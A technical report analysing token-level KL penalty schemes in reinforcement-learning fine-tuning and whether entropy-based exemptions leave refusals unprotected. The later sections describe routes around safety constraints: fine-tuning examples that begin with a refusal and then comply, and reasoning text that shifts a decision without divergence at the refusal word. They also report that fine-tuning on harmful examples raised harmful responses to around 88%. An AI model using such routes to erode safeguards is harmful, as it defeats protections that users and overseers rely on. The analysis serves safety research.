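$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \beta_t\,\mathrm{KL}_t\Big]$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the token-level KL at position $t$. To improve reasoning, some researchers lower the KL penalty where the model is uncertain, which leaves it freer to change its approach. Others raise the penalty on the tokens that begin a refusal, in order to preserve refusals. These aims conflict if a safety-relevant decision falls at an uncertain position.

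### Lower prices at uncertain positions

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, weight the penalty by how certain the reference policy was:

$$\beta_t = \alpha\left(\frac{H_{\max}-H_t}{H_{\max}}\right)^{k}$$

Here $H_t$ is the reference policy's token entropy, $H_{\max}$ is the entropy of a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and $\alpha$ is the ordinary penalty strength. A larger $k$ makes the penalty fall more steeply as entropy rises.

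One trial used a version of GPT-2 with 85 million parameters, trained to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out its working digit by digit. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct sums with eight-digit numbers. At a few tokens, the model had to deal with the extra digit and tended to treat the number as shorter, and an error at any of these made the final answer wrong. With a KL penalty weighted differently across positions, the model learned the right choices and kept them, and its accuracy was significantly higher. With the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice often fell back to its starting level.

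The reference policy was noticeably less certain at these tokens than elsewhere, so the weighting loosened the penalty in the right places. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that the weighting doesn't deal with overconfidence. If the reference policy had been confidently wrong about the extra digit, the penalty would have discouraged correcting the mistake at almost full strength. The weights are also never above 1, so the weighted penalty is weaker overall. Only a comparison with a weaker uniform penalty would separate the effect of that overall reduction from the effect of varying the penalty by position.

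The setting of $k$ might not carry over to larger models, because $H_{\max}$ grows with the vocabulary. With 150,000 tokens, $H_{\max}$ is 11.9 nats, so a position split 50/50 between two tokens would keep 94% of the penalty at $k=1$, 55% at $k=10$ and 0.25% at $k=100$.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a simpler rule in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*. Their method, Archer, sets the KL penalty coefficient to zero for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each response and to 0.001 for the rest. It also raises the clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.5 for the high-entropy tokens. They set the entropy threshold separately for each response because a threshold for the whole batch could classify as few as 4.34% of the tokens in a low-entropy response as high-entropy.

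The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. The entropy mask is Wang and colleagues' method of training only on forking tokens.

| Starting model | GRPO, no KL penalty | Entropy mask | Archer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.6% | 65.0% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.3% | 65.3% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.8% | not reported | 74.6% |

The GRPO baseline has no KL penalty, so Archer differs from it by adding a small penalty at confident tokens, not by loosening one at uncertain tokens. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without that penalty, its score on a programming benchmark fell from 29.4% to 26.6%, close to GRPO's 26.0%. Raising the penalty weight to 0.005 also lowered the score, to 26.2%. Each setting has only a single score, so the drop on either side could be partly due to chance. Liu and colleagues also report that a uniform penalty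 slowed learning and gave worse final results, which supports exempting the uncertain tokens more directly.

A version of Archer that excluded the confident tokens from training scored 66.0% on Qwen3-4B, only 1.1 points less than the version that trained on them under a penalty.

### Higher prices where entropy is collapsing

Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, penalise changes at confident tokens far more heavily. Their method, SENT, applies no KL penalty to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and uses a coefficient of 0.5 for most of the others. It raises the coefficient to 2 for confident tokens with a high covariance between log-probability and advantage, which tend to reduce entropy fastest. These make up about 0.02% of tokens, or fewer than one per response on average, even at the training limit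 of 2,048 tokens.

SENT also starts training with questions on which the model's answers mostly agree, then moves on to ones where they vary more. The table shows a 1.5-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy, averaged over six sets of mathematics problems. The averages are this report's own calculations from the published scores.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.9% |
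| GRPO | 35.4% |
| GRPO, easier questions first | 42.1% |
| GRPO, price of 0.5 at confident tokens | 42.3% |
| GRPO, prices of 0.5 and 2 | 43.3% |
| Full SENT | 43.8% |
| GRPO with entropy mask | 42.6% |

Ordinary GRPO made this model worse, so a large part of each method's apparent gain comes from comparison with a bad baseline. Changing the order of the questions helped almost as much as changing the penalty. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the penalty did only slightly better than masking. Much of the benefit may therefore come from limiting changes at confident tokens, whether by a penalty or by leaving those tokens out of the loss.

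SENT also beat GRPO on Qwen3-14B, by 8 points on AIME 2024 and 11 on AIME 2025, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the question order. Some caution about those results is justified, because SENT's two scores on MATH500 in the table are identical to its two scores on AMC 2023, which suggests a copying error.

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) exempt uncertain tokens for nearly the opposite reason. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, they regard stretches of low-probability tokens as mostly filler. If a correct response exceeds a length limit, they remove the KL penalty from those stretches and add a term that makes the tokens less likely. In one example, an early "Wait" with an above-average log-probability led to a useful correction, while a later "Wait" with a log-probability far below average reopened a settled step and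 wasted 700 tokens.

For Qwen-8B, the method cut the average response from 6,252 to 1,476 tokens, while accuracy rose from 61.9% to 62.7%. A version that kept the uniform penalty and changed the advantages instead averaged 2,313 tokens and reached 68.3% accuracy, so responses could be shortened without removing the penalty.

### Constraining the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues tried to protect refusals during supervised fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples in the ordinary way, harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps, and the predictions changed most at the first few tokens. Their alternative multiplies each token's gradient by

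$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(-\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before fine-tuning. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was originally. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. Once a token is ten times as likely as before, its gradient falls to 2% of normal if it is one of tokens 2 to 5, but only to 89% if it comes later.

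| Fine-tuning data | Model | Harmful, ordinary training | Harmful, constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | Llama-2 | 88.9% | 4.6% | | |
| Harmful examples | Gemma | 81.6% | 1.9% | | |
| Examples of absolute obedience | Llama-2 | 79.5% | 8.1% | | |
| Examples of absolute obedience | Gemma | 83.6% | 9.1% | | |
| Dialogue summaries | Llama-2 | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
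| Mathematics | Llama-2 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |
| Mathematics | Gemma | 2.9% | 1.7% | 63.3 | 63.6 |

Both models gave harmful responses less than 2% of the time before fine-tuning. The constraint prevented most of the damage and usually had little effect on task performance, though Llama-2 improved only about three-quarters as much on mathematics as it did without the constraint. These runs used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how the constraint would affect a model that has to discover its own solutions through reinforcement learning.

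### Constraining a list of safety words

Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, choose words from the vocabulary instead of positions in the response. They make a "teacher" by adding a direction associated with refusal to the model's internal activations. The original model then writes responses to 100 harmful requests, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's. At every position, the loss covers only a set $S$ of 50 tokens that the teacher favours much more than the original model does:

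$$L_t = \sum_{v\in S}\pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(v)}$$

This differs from a penalty that keeps a model near its reference policy, because the teacher is meant to behave differently. The harmful column is an average over seven safety tests, and the capability column is an average over five tests of knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and programming.

| Model | Harmful before | Harmful after | Capability before | Capability after |
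|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.91% | 71.68 | 71.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 1.48% | 68.90 | 69.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% | 4.06% | 63.61 | 62.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% | 3.54% | 63.64 | 63.18 |

Capability barely changed, but safety improved much less in the Llama models than in the Qwen models. The teacher also refuses harmless requests, but none of the twelve tests directly measures how often the trained models do so. Applying the loss to the whole vocabulary lowered the average of the MATH and programming scores by 0.4 to 3.9 points, so limiting it to 50 tokens helped preserve capability.

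The restricted sum isn't a true KL divergence, because the probabilities in $S$ don't add up to 1. Each term is lowest when the model's probability is $1/e$ (about 37%) of the teacher's. If the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 90%, that token's term is lowest when the model gives it about 33%. This weaker pull towards the teacher may partly explain why capability survives. When Li and colleagues rescaled the probabilities in $S$ to add up to 1, harmful responses from Qwen2.5-7B fell further, to 0.21%, but capability also fell, to 66.13.

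Two other methods restrain lists of safety tokens during fine-tuning. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026) constrains the logits of a predefined set. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) ranks tokens by their relevance to safety and applies a weighted KL penalty to the highest-ranked ones at each position in the answer. Both methods depend on choosing the right tokens, but neither has to predict where a refusal will occur.

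When Li and colleagues chose the tokens from the original Llama-3-8B's responses instead of the teacher's, the list consisted mostly of line breaks and other formatting. After training with this list, the model gave harmful responses to 75% of the requests in one test, up from 1%. The words they found also depended on how much of each response they analysed. With Qwen2.5-7B, they found words such as "Sorry" when they analysed only the first token, and words such as "illegal" and "unethical" when they analysed the first seven.

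### Whether uncertain positions include safety decisions

None of these experiments measures how many safety-relevant decisions fall at positions that an entropy rule would exempt from the KL penalty. Archer's and SENT's reported tests cover only mathematics and programming.

For a plain refusal, the overlap is probably small, because the model usually gives refusing a high probability. But the wording may still be uncertain. After "I", Llama-2 might split its probability evenly between "cannot" and "apologize", both of which begin a refusal. An entropy rule would exempt that position. If the reference policy gave a compliant continuation a probability of 0.01% there, making it certain would require a KL divergence of 9.2 nats, which the penalty would not count.

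*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that entropy can be high even when one token is a clear favourite, and proposes measuring the gap in probability between the top two tokens instead. With one token at 90% and a hundred others at 0.1% each, the gap is 0.899, so a penalty based on the gap would still apply. It would also exempt an even choice between two refusals, though, because the gap there is zero.

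Exempting a fixed percentage of tokens is also a problem. Archer exempts a fifth of every response, so a 300-token refusal would have 60 exempt tokens even if the model were confident about every token.

The exemption can also appear partway through training in SENT, which uses the current model's entropy. Suppose the probability of a refusal starts at 99.9% and training on other tasks gradually erodes it. When the choice between refusing and complying reaches 60/40, its entropy is 0.67 nats, and SENT might remove the penalty just when it is most needed to preserve the refusal. The penalty would return once the entropy fell again, but by then the model might be complying with high probability. Vassoyan and colleagues avoid this problem by using the reference policy's entropy.

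Exempting some tokens from the KL penalty removes more protection when the KL coefficient on the other tokens is higher. Suppose a choice starts at a probability of 0.1% and earns 1 more reward than the alternative. Under the plain KL-penalised objective, its optimal probability is almost 100% with Archer's coefficient of 0.001, 0.7% with SENT's 0.5 and 0.2% with 2. Archer's penalty would therefore hardly protect a confident refusal even at the tokens where it applied. SENT's penalty could protect one, but only if the training data included requests that the model should refuse.

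Researchers could measure the overlap by running a reference policy on harmful requests, forcing alternative tokens at each position and estimating how each one changes the chance of a harmful answer. They could then use those estimates to calculate how KL divergence would be spread across positions in the policy that complies with the requests using the least total KL divergence. The penalty would miss the share at exempt positions.

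### How a decision can avoid the constraint

A constraint on the first five tokens doesn't directly prevent a model from beginning with a refusal and then complying. Later tokens offer little protection by themselves. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful response 42.1% of the time when Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied 40. Someone who knew about the constraint could write fine-tuning examples that open with a refusal and then give the harmful answer. Qi and colleagues tested the constraint against attacks from earlier work, so their results don't show how well it would withstand this one. In a reasoning model, the first five tokens may also just begin the reasoning, long before the model decides whether to answer.

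A change earlier in the text can also get around a constraint on a later decision word, because token-level KL compares both models after the same preceding text. Suppose the reference policy normally refuses a request, but complies 90% of the time after writing in its reasoning that the user is a qualified professional. A model trained to always write that sentence can comply 90% of the time with no divergence at the decision word, so a larger penalty on that word wouldn't help. A uniform penalty would also count the divergence from writing the sentence, which is 6.9 nats if the reference policy writes it in only 1 of 1,000 responses. The same problem could arise with Ma and colleagues' format, where the decision word is easy to find but depends on the assessment before it.

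Qi and colleagues also tried a remedy that doesn't rely on one position. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals, half the time inserting up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. The new model gave a harmful response in 2.8% of cases after five supplied tokens of a harmful answer, and in 4.5% after 40. Its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the protection, though often less completely than in the original model.

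### Other ways to measure the change

The figures below, which are original calculations, compare KL with chi-squared divergence for the same changes in a yes-or-no behaviour.

| Change in probability | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 99% | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 1% to 50% | 1.61 | 24 |
| One in a million to 1% | 0.08 | 100 |
| One in a million to 99% | 13.6 | 980,000 |

For a behaviour with reference probability $p$ that earns 1 more than everything else, the best policy under a chi-squared penalty of strength $\lambda$ has probability

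$$q = \min\left(1,\ p+\frac{p(1-p)}{2\lambda}\right)$$

With a chi-squared penalty at $\lambda = 0.04$, a behaviour that starts at one in a billion rises only to 13.5 in a billion, whereas under a KL penalty of the same strength it rises to 98.6%. A behaviour that starts at 8.2% can still rise to 100% under chi-squared. The chi-squared penalty also prevents policies from exploiting heavy-tailed rewards while incurring almost no penalty, provided that the reward has finite variance under the reference policy.

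However, chi-squared grows very quickly with response length, because the values of $1+\chi^2$ for independent choices multiply. A hundred small, independent changes of wording with a chi-squared of 0.1 each add up to about 5 nats of KL, but their combined chi-squared is nearly 14,000. A chi-squared penalty on whole responses would therefore mostly discourage harmless rewording. Chi-squared is also hard to estimate from samples, because a few very unusual responses can account for most of it.

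Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues have proposed applying a chi-squared penalty to state occupancy, which is how often a policy visits each situation. Such a penalty could suit agents better than one that compares tokens. One unusual command might put an agent in a situation that the reference policy almost never reaches. If the agent then acts as the reference policy would, its later tokens add no KL, but an occupancy penalty still counts the time it spends there. The method is harder to apply to text because a state includes everything written so far, so almost no state occurs twice. Developers would have to group similar states or train a classifier to estimate how unusual each one is.

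A limit on the worst-case KL divergence would prevent large changes in individual situations that an average limit can allow. For example, an average limit of 0.1 nats allows a 100-nat change in one episode in 1,000, but a limit of 10 nats on every prompt would rule it out. However, developers could only check the prompts they had tried, and 10 nats is still enough to make a behaviour that occurs one time in 20,000 occur every time.

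A stricter rule would stop any response from becoming more than, say, 1,000 times as likely as before, so no behaviour could become more than 1,000 times as common. But the rule would also prevent much of what reasoning training does, because raising the probability of each of 40 ordinary choices from 50% to 95% makes that sequence of choices about 140 billion times as likely. Limiting each token to a tenfold increase would allow more learning, but three such increases would make a sequence 1,000 times as likely.
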